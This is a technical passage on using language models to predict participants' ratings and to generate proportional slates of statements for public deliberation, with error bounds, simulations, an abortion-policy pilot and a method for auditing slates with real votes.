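Fish and colleagues ran this test on their August 2024 survey about abortion policy. Each of the 100 participants answered open questions, rated five example statements from 0 to 6 and explained each rating. GPT-4o predicted each rating from the person's answers and their ratings and explanations for the other four statements, making 500 predictions in total. Those four ratings give some indication of how strictly the person uses the scale.

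The model outputs a single digit, but it also assigns a probability to every digit on the scale. Fish and colleagues use the average weighted by these probabilities, which leaves fewer ties when the procedure selects which voters to match. But the average can hide the model's uncertainty. If the model assigns a probability of 50% each to 0 and 6, the prediction is 3, which is three levels off whichever is right. An organiser should keep all the probabilities to see which predictions are doubtful.

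The average error of 0.93 levels and the 86.7% of correctly ordered pairs mentioned earlier come from this test. Accuracy was 87.4% for pairs of ratings by the same participant and 83.3% for pairs of ratings of the same statement. The second figure matters more for matching, because the procedure has to find the voters who like a given statement most. Algorithm 1 also compares predictions with a required level, so a predictor whose predictions are all two levels too low would miss many approvals even though it orders every pair correctly.

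PROSE has less information to work with, since its only input is whatever text each person wrote. It prompts GPT-4o for two scores from 1 to 6. Agreement measures how much of the statement the person would accept, and specificity measures how much of the person's own opinion the statement covers. The predicted utility is agreement − (6 − specificity)/5, so a vague statement loses up to one point. PROSE includes this correction because language models tended to overrate short, generic statements.

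To check this predictor, Boehmer and colleagues used votes from an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green with 2,031 users. They selected the 51 users who had cast at least five upvotes and five downvotes on other people's comments, and randomly drew five of each for every user. For 84% of these users, the average prediction was higher for the upvoted comments than for the downvoted ones (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 92.1%).

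This is an easier test than ordering individual pairs, because averaging five predictions removes much of the noise. If the predictions are normally distributed and equally informative for every user, 84% on this test corresponds to ordering about 67% of individual pairs correctly. The 51 users were unusually active, so the result is weak evidence about people who wrote only one comment.

The test rightly excludes votes on a user's own comments, because Polis automatically records authors as agreeing with what they submit. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), an analysis of 119 Polis conversations, used authors' earlier votes to predict their stance on 6,980 of their own statements. It predicted disagreement in 18.5% of cases. Some of these predictions are surely wrong, but a test shouldn't treat an automatic vote as the user's actual judgment.

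An average error, like β, depends on the scale. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) uses a prompt to predict a participant's agreement with a recommendation, from 0 to 100, based on a transcript of what they said. An error of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6 would be about 15.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

### More recent measurements

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so these results describe what was possible in 2024. An organiser should repeat the test with the model that will do the work. Fish and colleagues published their participants' responses, so it is easy to repeat their 500 predictions. However, a newer model may have seen those responses in training, so ratings from the organiser's own consultation are safer.

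In 2026, Blair and colleagues tested the preference-trained embedding described earlier and 25 existing text-embedding models on the same 11 datasets. The best existing model was Sentence-T5-XL, an open model from 2022, which ordered 65.2% of pairs correctly. Voyage-4-large, a commercial model released in January 2026, reached 60.5%. Newer embedding models therefore aren't necessarily better at predicting what people endorse.

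A harder test revealed the reason. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of participants' texts, one expressing the same opinion in different words and the other expressing the opposite opinion in similar words. A good predictor should place the first version closer to the original.

| Version of Sentence-T5-XL | Correct on real preferences | Correct on rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2% | 48.3% |
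| Trained on synthetic rewritten texts | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Fitted to each topic with participants' votes | 77.6% | 81.1% |

The original model did slightly worse than guessing on the rewritten texts, and some other widely used models were right less than 10% of the time. These models do better on ordinary data because people who agree often use similar words. But a generator's wording is its own, so a predictor that relies on shared vocabulary may fail on the generated statements it is needed for.

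Votes from the topic itself helped most with real preferences. About 50 known preferences per topic were enough to outperform general-purpose training, and the gains levelled off at about 1,000. A consultation that already collects votes can improve its predictions by using them, with little extra effort.

On the abortion survey, the fitted version reached 88.3%, close to GPT-4o's 87.4% for pairs from the same participant. The two tests split the data differently, so the small gap means little. The fitted version had also learned from other participants' ratings of the same five statements. In a real run, the predictor has to work on statements that nobody has rated yet.

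Blair and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify 913 errors of the trained model. It attributed 61% to misleading similarity in wording and 20.5% to participants' texts that revealed too little about their views. In the Bowling Green data, where comments are short, the second cause accounted for 73% of the errors. A stronger model can't recover an opinion that a participant never expressed, so the organiser has to ask for more text, as Fish and colleagues did in a survey that took participants a median of 26 minutes.

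### What to report instead of β

Even a test with no large errors doesn't establish β. Suppose that none of 500 predictions misses by more than three levels. If they were independent random draws, we could say with 95% confidence that at most 0.6% of all predictions miss by more than that. In a run with 280,000 predictions, there could still be almost 1,700 such errors. If the 500 predictions come from only 100 people, the errors for each person may be related. Treating each person as a single draw raises the limit to 3%.

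An organiser can instead report how often errors exceed a certain size. The median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile are much more informative than the mean, and the organiser should report them separately for ratings that are too high and ratings that are too low.

These frequencies can also support a guarantee. We can extend the bound for yes-or-no approvals by allowing errors of up to t levels and counting only the voters whose error is larger. For any statement, let f₋ be the largest number of voters whose predicted rating is more than t levels too low, and f₊ the largest number for whom it is more than t levels too high. Suppose the generator's only fault is reaching a share γ of the best support, and the slate has k places of equal length. Then any group that rates some statement at ℓ or higher and has at least

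(n/k + f₋)/γ + k·f₊

members contains someone who truly rates their matched statement at ℓ − 2t or higher.

The proof is the same as before, applied when the required level has fallen to ℓ − t. If every member truly rated their matched statement below ℓ − 2t, anyone removed by then would have a prediction more than t levels too high. At most k·f₊ members can have been removed this way. For the remaining members, the generator finds a statement with enough supporters at level ℓ, and the predictor places all but f₋ of those supporters at ℓ − t or higher. This step requires the version of Algorithm 1 that also sends queries for higher levels.

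With 1,000 voters, five places, γ = 0.8 and a tolerance of one level, the required group size grows quickly:

| Voters misjudged by more than one level, in each direction | Smallest group the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 250 |
| 1% | 313 |
| 2% | 375 |
| 5% | 563 |
| 10% | 875 |

A mean error of 0.93 fits the 2% row only if the other 96% of predictions are off by at least 0.7 levels on average but never by more than one. That would be odd, so the true share of errors of more than one level was probably well above 2%. A tolerance of two levels would have fewer exceptions, but the guarantee would be very weak because it would allow a shortfall of four levels on a seven-level scale.

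The counts in the bound must hold for every statement in the run, but a test measures averages over the statements it includes. The test should therefore include statements that came close to winning, as well as examples written in advance.

A predictor can also have a low overall error rate and still fail for a minority. The organiser should define opinion groups from people's real answers, not from the model's predictions, and report false and missed approvals for each group. An ordinary sample has too few people from small groups for this. A group that makes up 10% of the population has about ten members in a sample of 100. If the predictor makes no serious mistake for any of those ten, its true failure rate in the group could still be as high as 26%. With 60 members and no failures, the limit falls to about 5%, so it makes sense to invite extra people from small groups.

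Some of the measured error comes from voters, who may rate a statement 5 today and 4 next week. If the organiser asks some people to rate a few statements twice, the differences show how accurate any predictor could be. The predictor's input must also exclude anything that reveals the rating. When Blair and colleagues compared predictions with survey ratings, they left out the participant's written explanation of the rating being predicted.

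### How the generators work

Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered generative queries poorly when given a single prompt. When they asked it to find a like-minded group and then write a statement for that group, it had trouble finding the group but wrote the statement well. They therefore used a separate clustering method to find the group and used GPT-4o only to write the statement.

GPT-4o summarised each participant's answers in bullet points, and 50 of these points were drawn at random. The model then rated how well each of the 50 points matched each participant. These ratings place every participant in a 50-dimensional space, where standard clustering methods find groups of people who are close together.

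For each cluster, the model follows a second prompt to list common themes and key disagreements before writing the statement. Its instructions are to make the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible and to leave out anything that a member fundamentally rejects.

Each query generates several statements and keeps the one with the best predicted ratings. In the abortion survey, Fish and colleagues divided the remaining voters into clusters of n/k people and added two groups of five and two groups of ten. Smaller groups tend to agree on more, so their statements can be more specific. Unused statements from earlier rounds also remained candidates.

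PROSE works similarly, with two ways to measure how close voters are, one based on ratings like those above and the other on an OpenAI text embedding. One of its grouping methods gives every voter a similar chance of being in the group, so that people with unusual opinions aren't overlooked just because they have few neighbours.

Making several attempts helps because the first group may be a bad one. Its members may share a view that nobody else holds, or their embeddings may be close only because they write alike. In tests by Blair and colleagues, the OpenAI embedding used in PROSE ordered only 57.7% of preferences correctly on the Bowling Green data. They also used embeddings to cluster Remesh participants and checked their votes. With Sentence-T5-XL, participants agreed with comments from their own cluster only 5.6 percentage points more often than with comments from other clusters. After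 training on rewritten texts, the difference was 6.7 points.

### Testing the generated statements

To test the writing step, Fish and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and compared generated statements with the four that the members had written. They scored each statement by the lowest predicted rating in the group. A single generated statement scored higher than all four participants' statements in 61.1% of cases, and the best of four generated statements did so in 79.0%.

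The two figures need different baselines. If the model wrote exactly as well as the participants, one generated statement would be the best of five 20% of the time, and the best of four generated statements would beat the best of four human ones 50% of the time. So 79.0% is a good result, but a smaller improvement over its baseline than it first appears.

Attempts for the same group also often fail together. If every attempt had an independent 61.1% chance of winning, at least one of four would win 97.7% of the time. The actual rate was 79.0%, so some groups must be much harder than others. A participant may already have written a very good compromise, or the four participants may have little in common. In such cases, a different grouping method or writer may help more than another attempt.

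Groups of four are also much smaller than the groups the procedure has to serve. In a second test, Fish and colleagues drew 80 of the 100 participants at random and looked for a statement with the highest possible 20th-highest rating, as the second round of Process 1 requires for a slate of five. Each attempt picked a random person, added their nine nearest neighbours and wrote a statement for these ten. Over 50 draws of 80 participants, a single attempt brought the predicted 20th-highest rating close to the maximum about half the time but sometimes did badly. The best of four attempts was almost always close to the maximum.

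For Process 1, a statement that 20 people truly rate at the top of the scale is an exact answer, because no statement can have a higher 20th-highest rating. But Algorithm 1 needs the statement with the most supporters. If the best statement had 40 supporters at the top level, this answer would have only half as many.

### When one predictor does both jobs

All these scores come from the same approval query that the procedure uses, and the participants in the test never rated the generated statements. If the predictor overrates fluent, balanced prose, the generator appears better than it is.

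The winner's curse makes this worse, because the predictor picks the best of several attempts and then scores it. More attempts will always seem to help under this test. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they had to use predictions as a proxy. They mention a 2022 system by Bakker and colleagues whose generated statements beat participants' statements in 78% of comparisons, compared with 87.2% for Fish and colleagues' system. But the 78% came from participants' real preferences and the 87.2% from predicted ones, so we can't tell from these numbers which generator is better.

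Boehmer and colleagues scored their finished slates with a different predictor from the one PROSE uses. This reduced the unfair advantage that a procedure has when it selects statements for high scores on one predictor and the same predictor scores the result. The second predictor works through four written steps before giving a rating, including what the statement omits and what it contradicts.

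In the test with 51 Polis users, each of the two predictors was right for 84% of the users. Boehmer and colleagues also measured how much higher each predictor's predictions were for a user's upvoted comments than for the downvoted ones. The correlation between the two predictors in this gap was only 0.13, which they take as evidence that the predictors are relatively independent.

But the two predictors' mistakes overlapped. Both were right for 39 users, exactly one was right for eight, and both were wrong for four. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect both to be wrong for about one user. The sample is too small to measure the overlap precisely, but both predictors use GPT-4o, so shared biases are likely. The low correlation is also a drawback, because the size of the gap one predictor finds for a user is a poor guide to the gap the other will find.

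A model from another developer would be a better second judge, though it may have learned similar biases from similar text. Only ratings from the people concerned can establish whether they like the statements.

### Setting a limit on γ

With real ratings, an organiser can show that a generator is worse than claimed. Suppose a query covers 100 voters and sets the support level at 6. At that level, 30 of them support the generated statement, and 40 support a statement that a facilitator then writes. For this query γ is at most 30/40 = 0.75, assuming δ = 0. If 36 voters support the generated statement at level 5, allowing δ = 1 raises the limit to 36/40 = 0.9. These limits hold only if the facilitator's statement is short enough to fall within the range that μ covers.

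Failing to find a better statement doesn't prove that γ is 1. The only certain lower limit on γ comes from the number of voters. If 30 of 100 voters support the generated statement, it has at least 30% of the best possible support, because no statement can have more than 100 supporters. This limit doesn't carry over to other groups or levels, so one good query can't establish γ for the whole procedure.

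Existing ratings provide more challenges of this kind. The organiser can take a statement that people have already rated and give the generator those people's texts without the statement. The same people then rate the generator's answer. If the hidden statement had 40 supporters and the answer has 30, the answer has at least a quarter less support than the best possible statement. Repeating this for statements popular with different minorities shows where the generator does badly.

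### Estimating both losses with real ratings

The following protocol estimates the generation and selection losses for a procedure that returns one statement. We designed it around the split into two losses:

1. **Save the whole pool.** Keep every generated statement and its predictions, including statements that the procedure rejected.
2. **Collect rival statements.** Ask people who haven't seen the pool to write statements within the same length limit. Participants' own summaries are an easy source, and a facilitator who has read all the responses may find compromises that individual participants miss.
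3. **Ask a first panel to rate the pool and the rivals.** Draw its members at random from the population, show the statements in random order and don't reveal who wrote them. The ratings pick two finalists, the best generated statement and the best rival.
4. **Ask a second panel to rate the finalists and the chosen statement.** Use different people, because the finalists' averages from the first panel are likely to be too high.

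Suppose the second panel gives the chosen statement an average of 4.7, the best generated one 5.0 and the best rival 5.4. Apart from sampling error, the selection loss is then at least 5.0 − 4.7 = 0.3, and the total loss is at least 5.4 − 4.7 = 0.7. The selection loss may be larger because the first panel may have overlooked a better generated statement, and the total loss may be larger because there may be a better rival that nobody wrote.

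The remaining 0.4 estimates the generation loss, but the true loss could be smaller. If the first panel overlooked a generated statement with a true average of 5.4, comparison with the rival reveals no generation loss, and the selection loss is 0.7.

Sampling error is considerable. If the difference between a person's ratings of two statements has a standard deviation of two levels across people, a second panel of 400 people gives a 95% margin of about 0.2 levels on the mean difference. The selection loss of 0.3 would then be distinguishable from zero, but not with a panel of 100, where the margin is about 0.4.

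To show a generation loss, the organiser needs an upper limit on the true average rating of every statement in the pool. With 20 generated statements, 100 ratings each and a standard deviation of two levels, the organiser can be 95% confident that none of the 20 true averages is more than about 0.56 above its measured average. If the highest measured average is 5.1, the best generated statement could have a true average as high as 5.66, which is above the rival's 5.4. With 1,000 ratings each, the limit falls to about 5.28. The rival's 5.4 is then good evidence of a generation loss, provided that its own margin of error is small.

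A long run may produce thousands of statements, too many for a panel to rate. The organiser can instead have the panel rate the statements with the highest predictions and a random sample of the rest. If none of 60 randomly chosen statements is better than the one the system selected, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the rest are better. In a pool of 2,800, that could still be 140 statements, so this method gives only a lower limit on the selection loss.

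The same design works for whole slates. Each panel member rates every statement on the competing slates, and the organiser compares the slates by the average rating members give to the statements they are matched with. All the slates must satisfy the same proportionality requirement, or the difference in average ratings will include welfare lost by meeting that requirement.

Finally, the organiser can run the approval query on the best rival. If the rival's predicted average is higher than the chosen statement's, a procedure that picks the highest predicted average would have chosen the rival if the generator had written it, so a better generator would help. If the rival's predicted average is lower, the procedure would have rejected this better statement even if the generator had written it, so the organiser needs to improve the predictor first.

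## What errors do to slates in simulations and with real opinions

The proven bounds describe the worst case, but an organiser also needs to know what usually happens. Simulations can show this for errors of a known size. Slates built from real opinions are closer to practice, but nobody knows exactly how large the errors are.

### A simulated town with five issues

Boehmer and colleagues simulated 60 voters, each with a random position, numbered 1 to 5, on each of five issues. A statement takes a position on one or more issues, and its length is the number of issues it covers. The budget is 15, so a statement needs four voters for every issue it covers, or 20 if it covers all five.

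For each issue in a statement, a voter gets 2 points minus the distance between the statement's position and their own. A statement that matches a voter exactly on three issues is therefore worth 6 to them. (The paper's formula has 2.5 points instead of 2. But then even a random five-issue statement would average 4.5, about what the procedures achieved with exact queries, so the reported results appear to use 2.)

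There are only 7,775 possible statements, so a computer can find the exact answer to any query and then add an error of a chosen size. The approval query returns the true utility plus a random whole number from −β to β. The generative query lists all statements that satisfy the (γ, δ, μ) definition and returns one at random.

Boehmer and colleagues ran three versions of Algorithm 1 on 100 random populations. Two are the fast and complex versions described earlier. The third, called uniform, accepts only statements that cover all five issues, so its slate resembles an ordinary committee with three members. Since each voter controls only a quarter of an issue, the fast and complex versions try the same length limits here and differ only in the complex version's extra queries for higher levels.

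| Errors | Average utility: complex | Fast | Uniform | Populations with a violation: complex | Fast | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.56 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| β = δ = 1, γ = μ = 0.85 | 4.26 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 45 | 65 | 98 |
| β = δ = 2, γ = μ = 0.7 | 3.44 | 3.15 | 2.96 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| β = δ = 3, γ = μ = 0.55 | 2.95 | 2.62 | 2.79 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

With exact queries, only the uniform version violates cBJR, which it does in 31 of the 100 populations. For example, suppose 12 voters agree on three issues and disagree on the other two. They are entitled to a three-issue statement worth 6 to each, but the uniform version can't use one and may match all 12 to five-issue statements that they rate lower. The uniform version also has the highest average utility, so an organiser who compared only average utilities would choose it.

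The smallest errors lower average utility by 0.23 levels in the complex version, 0.63 in the fast version and 1.20 in the uniform version. Utility falls more for voters at the 10th percentile, from 1.51 to 0.98 in the complex version and from 1.33 to 0.05 in the uniform version.

The fast version has no guarantee once β is 1, but it doesn't collapse here as it did in the town where everyone thinks alike. There, the predictor underrated every statement for every voter. Random errors underrate a statement for some voters and overrate it for others, so a good statement usually keeps some of its approvers.

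Giving everyone the same statement, with position 3 on every issue, would yield an average utility of about 4.0. With the smallest errors, the complex version still does better than this, but the fast version does not, and with larger errors none of the three does. This comparison is unusually unfavorable to the slates, because random opinions don't form camps and a middle position therefore suits most people fairly well. If every voter instead held position 1 or 5 on each issue, the same statement would have a utility of 0 for all of them.

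### When every error is as large as allowed

In a second set of runs, the predictor was off by exactly β every time, up or down at random. The generator chose among the least-supported statements its parameters allowed.

| Errors | Average utility: complex | Fast | Uniform | Populations with a violation: complex | Fast | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = δ = 1, γ = μ = 0.85 | 4.01 | 3.73 | 3.17 | 68 | 81 | 100 |
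| β = δ = 2, γ = μ = 0.7 | 2.73 | 1.97 | 1.81 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| β = δ = 3, γ = μ = 0.55 | 2.46 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the largest errors, the complex version's lead over the fast version grows from 0.33 levels to 1.58. In the first set of runs, the complex version may have led partly because it had more candidates, since every extra query was another random draw. That explanation is weaker here, because the generator always returns one of the worst statements it can. The margin in levels probably protects the complex version.

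The uniform version averages 0.79, lower than the 2.0 that a random five-issue statement would give. A generator that always returns the worst permitted statement can therefore do more harm than one that picks statements at random.

### How far the results lie from the proven bound

The tables count violations of exact cBJR, but Theorem 3.2 guarantees only a weaker property. With the smallest errors, it allows a shortfall of three levels, and a complaint about a five-issue statement needs 28 voters instead of 20, because 20/(0.85 × 0.85) ≈ 27.7. The 45 populations with a violation are therefore compatible with the theorem.

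Boehmer and colleagues also measured how serious the violations were. For each tolerated shortfall, they found the largest group-size factor at which a slate still failed and averaged it over the 100 populations. All three versions did much better than the bound, although the theorem covers only the complex one. The paper gives these results only as a chart. The uniform version had substantial violations even with small errors, but they grew little as the errors increased. Violations in the other two versions started smaller and kept growing.

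With the largest errors, the bound guarantees almost nothing. It allows a shortfall of nine levels, and a complaint about a five-issue statement would need 67 voters in a town of 60. The complex version still averaged 2.95 with random errors and 2.46 with full-size errors, both better than a random five-issue statement.

Real errors could easily do more damage than these. In both sets of runs, the direction of each prediction error is independent of the others, but a language model may misjudge a whole community in the same direction. The simulated voters also form no communities. Any group that agrees on something does so by chance, so we can infer little from the results about a close-knit minority.

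The errors are also small relative to the scale. A voter's utilities for two statements can differ by up to 20 levels, so β = 1 is a twentieth of the range, compared with a sixth on a seven-level rating scale. GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6 would correspond to about three levels here, but the simulated predictor with β = 3 is off by only 1.7 levels on average in the first set of runs. This comparison is rough because few simulated utilities come near either end of the range.

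The simulation hardly tests μ. With μ = 0.85 and a limit of five issues, the generator still searches all statements, because 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 rounds up to 5. For lower values of μ, the fast and complex versions can usually compensate by using a limit above five. This doesn't make the answer longer, since no statement in the simulation covers more than five issues. Real statements have no such maximum, so a wordy generator would do more harm in practice.

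### PROSE on reviews and town comments

Boehmer and colleagues then tested PROSE, their GPT-4o implementation, on four sets of real texts. Two sets each contain 80 reviews of a contraceptive pill, one contains 80 reviews of a weight-loss drug, and the last contains the comments of 41 Bowling Green participants. PROSE received each reviewer's text but not their rating of the drug.

The four sets are test cases rather than samples of a population. More than 70% of the original reviewers of the weight-loss drug gave it 9 or 10 out of 10, which would have made a proportional summary too easy, so Boehmer and colleagues evened out the ratings. They also picked the 41 Bowling Green participants by hand so that their suggestions would overlap.

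They compared PROSE with four simpler methods:

- Topic only: GPT-4o writes a proportional slate from the topic and a word limit, without seeing any participant's text.
- Single prompt: GPT-4o gets the same instructions along with all the participants' texts.
- Clustering: an embedding model groups similar texts, and GPT-4o writes one statement for each group, using at most that group's share of the words.
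- Five statements: this variant of PROSE treats all statements as equally long and sets no word limit, so its slates are two to three times as long as the others.

GPT-4o, given a separate prompt, scored how fully each person's matched statement captured their opinion on a scale of 1 to 6. The reviewers and residents were not asked to rate the results themselves. A score of 3 means the statement captures a majority of the details, and 4 means about two thirds. The table gives the average score, followed by the share of 100 test statements that revealed a cBJR violation.

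| Method | Pill, even ratings | Pill, mostly extreme ratings | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42, 19% | 3.87, 14% | 3.39, 10% | 3.54, 5% |
| Five statements | 3.05, 31% | 3.11, 34% | 3.20, 20% | 2.76, 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14, 30% | 3.28, 23% | 3.02, 17% | 2.79, 37% |
| Single prompt | 2.76, 65% | 3.10, 36% | 2.75, 39% | 3.06, 13% |
| Topic only | 2.58, 68% | 2.77, 41% | 3.15, 19% | 2.54, 32% |

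PROSE has the highest average and the fewest violations in every column. The difference is clearest among people the slates serve badly. With PROSE, the score at the 25th percentile is at least 3.00 in all four cases, while the single-prompt slates score between 2.00 and 2.09. The scoring prompt describes a 2 as slight agreement at best. The low single-prompt scores fit a finding by Zhu and colleagues, reported in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), that language-model summaries of deliberations under-represent minority voices.

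The comparison with clustering is the most informative because PROSE and clustering use the same prompt to write their statements. That prompt requires a very high level of detail, which the scoring also rewards, whereas the two zero-shot prompts specify short, strong opinions. PROSE beats clustering by 0.28 to 0.75 levels, which is roughly what it gains from trying many candidates and checking predicted approval before accepting one.

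Boehmer and colleagues describe the improvements in average score as statistically significant and put them at 10% to 40%. But for the weight-loss drug, PROSE's lead is 6% over the five-statement variant and 8% over the topic-only slate, and neither difference is significant at the 5% level. The topic-only slate, which used no one's opinion, also beat the single prompt, possibly because GPT-4o can already predict fairly well what people write about a well-known drug.

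The significance tests also account only for chance variation in the participants' scores. The comparison uses one slate per method for each set of texts, and another run could produce a different slate. Testing how reliably PROSE wins would require repeating the whole procedure several times.

The comparison puts PROSE at a disadvantage in one respect. For the single-prompt and topic-only slates, Boehmer and colleagues matched people to statements using the same scores that they used for the evaluation, whereas PROSE's slates kept the matching from its own run. Matching them with the evaluation scores too would typically have raised PROSE's average by about 15%.

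### What PROSE's violation rates measure

Even PROSE's slates fail exact cBJR under the evaluation scores, at least with the matching PROSE produced. A slate fails if even one test statement violates the axiom, and between 5% and 19% of them did. A better matching might remove some of these violations, since the axiom requires only that one suitable matching exists.

All 100 test statements for each slate came from those PROSE had generated during its run. This probably favours PROSE, which had already had a chance to select them, while the other methods had never seen them. It also means the test can detect poor selection but not poor generation. If PROSE never wrote a compromise that would have united two groups, that compromise could not appear among the test statements, and the slate would look better than it was.

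The scores also come from GPT-4o, which may repeat its mistakes when it evaluates a slate. The results are good evidence that PROSE finds slates that GPT-4o scores as more representative, but weaker evidence that those slates better represent the people who wrote the texts.

We can at least check the Bowling Green slate by reading it. It has 19 short statements, six of them about traffic. Their lengths show that those six represent 14 of the 41 participants, so traffic gets about a third of the slate. The four-word statement on arts funding represents one person. The proportions are easy to justify, but a reader has to add up six overlapping statements to learn how important traffic is to the participants.

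The five-statement slate for Bowling Green has the opposite problem. One of its statements combines traffic lights, turn lanes, the municipal utility's rates, internet access and an ice rink. Few people hold all of the views in it, which helps explain why the slate scores only 2.76 despite its extra length.

PROSE produces better slates but uses far more computation. A run uses millions of tokens, of which PROSE generates fewer than 100,000, so nearly all the computation goes into rereading people's texts for each new query. The single-prompt method reads each text only once.

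### The abortion-policy pilot

Fish and colleagues did ask real people to judge a slate. They ran Process 1 on the answers of the 100 US residents in their abortion survey to get five statements, then recruited another 100 residents to rate these from 0 to 6. Both samples matched the population by gender and 2020 voting behaviour, though younger adults were overrepresented. (Boehmer and colleagues describe an earlier pilot of the same approach, with hundreds of participants, about the personalisation of chatbots.)

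Three of the five statements support broadly legal abortion, one opposes it in most cases, and one falls in between. This fits the first sample's ratings of five example statements. When Fish and colleagues assigned each participant to their highest-rated example, splitting ties, about 60 favoured the two most pro-choice examples. Another 17 wanted to restrict abortion to certain circumstances, and 15 wanted it to be illegal. The remaining eight or so preferred a limit after the first trimester. No statement on the slate obviously represents them, but a group needs 20 members to claim one.

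The procedure filled two of the five places with statements that GPT-4o had written in an earlier round, which it could do only because it kept the candidates it had not selected then.

For comparison, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 100 participants' answers in a single prompt and asked it for five statements. The second sample rated all ten statements in random order. For each slate, Fish and colleagues matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

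| | Process 1 | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who gave a 5 or 6 | 84 | 78 |
| People who gave less than 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a complaint | 5 | 9 |

Both slates did very well. The second sample rated the ten statements at only 2.74 on average, so people didn't give high ratings to everything. Since no rating can exceed 6, generation and selection together can have lowered the average for Process 1 by at most 0.69 levels in this sample, compared with the best possible slate.

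The gap between the two slates is only 0.16 levels, and Fish and colleagues don't report a significance test for it. From the published counts, we estimate that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one level for each slate. If people's ratings of the two slates were uncorrelated, the 95% margin of error for the gap would be about 0.28 levels. The gap would be statistically significant only if the correlation were at least about two thirds. The responses are public, so anyone can calculate this correlation.

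The matching may also inflate both averages slightly, because it is based on the same ratings that are then averaged. If someone rates three nearly identical statements 5, 6 and 5, the matching can pick the 6. This can happen more often with the Process 1 slate than with the single-prompt slate, since three of its statements make almost the same point. A fair estimate would need each person to rate their matched statement again.

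Fish and colleagues looked for violations of BJR by using each slate's statements as alternatives to the other slate. With 100 people and five statements, a violation requires a group of 20. The largest group that could object to the Process 1 slate had five members, who all gave the top rating to a statement calling for abortion to be illegal in every case. The largest for the single-prompt slate had nine, who gave the top rating to one of the pro-choice statements from Process 1.

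Neither group is close to 20, so the test found no violation on either slate. The difference between five and nine is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two slates were tested against different alternatives. The single-prompt slate was tested against statements that Process 1 had selected for their broad predicted support. The test used only five alternatives for each slate, so some other statement might unite a larger group.

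The pilot tests whether a slate written for one sample also suits other people from the same population. It doesn't directly show how well the procedure represented the first 100 participants, whose opinions it used, because they never rated the finished statements. Opinions on the pilot's topic also fall into familiar camps, so a single prompt may do almost as well as the procedure there. The procedure could show a larger advantage on a local question with less familiar positions.

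Proportionality also leads to repetition, as in Bowling Green. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* argues that redundant opinions are undesirable when a slate must be short. In the abortion slate, the three pro-choice statements show that about 60% of people share that view, but the second and third add little else. An organiser could print one of them with the number of people it represents and use the space saved for another view.

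### Newer research

In a 2026 paper, Chooi and colleagues use synthetic preferences to compare a sampling algorithm with voting rules and language-model methods for finding a single statement of common ground. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, also from 2026, studies how to find slates that represent the views of a given set of simulations. Neither synthetic preferences nor simulations can show how real participants would rate the finished statements.

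The code for PROSE is public, so an organiser can run it with a current model, but any new statements will need new ratings from real people.

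## Auditing a finished slate with real votes

An organiser can check a finished slate without knowing how large the model's errors are by asking voters to rate the slate and some alternatives. Their ratings show whether a group large enough to deserve a place on the slate has a valid complaint.

### The violation search

A rival is any statement that the organiser tests against the slate. The search has five steps:

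1. Collect the rivals, and add the slate's own statements to them, because a large group may deserve a second copy of one.
2. Ask every voter to rate all these statements in random order, without saying which ones are on the slate.
3. Use the ratings to match voters evenly to the slate's statements.
4. For each rival and each level, count the voters who rate the rival at that level or higher and their matched statement below it.
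5. Compare each count with n/k. A count of n/k or more is a violation of BJR for this matching. If statements differ in length, the threshold for a rival of c words is c·n/B, rounded up.

With 100 rivals and seven levels, step 4 takes only 600 counts, since nobody can rate a statement below the lowest level.

Suppose ten voters are deciding what to do with an empty school. The slate has two statements, so a group needs five members to claim a place on it, and one rival statement is outside the slate.

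| Voters | Library (on the slate) | Sell the building (on the slate) | Workshops (rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The matching with the highest average assigns the library to voters 1 to 5 and the sale to voters 6 to 10, for an average of 4.0. But voters 6 to 10 all rate the workshops at 4 and the sale at 3, so this matching has a violation at level 4.

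If voters 5 and 6 swap assignments, voter 6 gets the library, which they rate at 4, and drops out of the count. Voter 5 gets the sale but doesn't join the count, because they rate the workshops at only 1. The count falls to four, and no other rival or level reaches five. The slate therefore satisfies BJR with respect to these three statements, although the average falls to 3.9.

BJR requires only one suitable matching, so the organiser has to look for one before declaring that a slate fails. A quick test is to compare each rival with every voter's favourite statement on the slate, ignoring balance. If a count reaches n/k, the slate fails under every balanced matching, because none can give a voter a statement they like better than their favourite.

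If the slate passes the quick test but the first matching fails, the organiser can search the other matchings with an integer program. Let x(i, w) be 1 if voter i is matched to statement w and 0 otherwise. The matching must be balanced, and for every rival α and level ℓ, the program requires

Σ x(i, w) ≤ ⌈n/k⌉ − 1,

where the sum covers all pairs in which voter i rates α at ℓ or higher and w below ℓ. With 100 voters and five statements, there are only 500 of these variables, which standard solvers can usually handle. If no solution exists, the slate fails BJR.

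The search is manageable partly because a group can propose only one rival at a time. *Auditing for Core Stability in Participatory Budgeting* (2022) lets groups propose several at once and proves that even approximating how far a committee is from satisfying every group is computationally intractable in general. *Computational Complexity of Strong and Average Justified Representation* (2026) proves similar hardness results for checking whether a committee satisfies two other variants of justified representation.

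The same ratings can also refute claims about the model's errors. In the earlier example of a town with 100 voters, the guarantee for Algorithm 1's complex version allowed at most 31 people to rate a given 20-word statement at 6 or higher while rating the statement the run matched them to below 3. If 32 people do so in the audit, at least one of the values claimed for β, γ, δ and μ is too optimistic.

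### Audits of past deliberations

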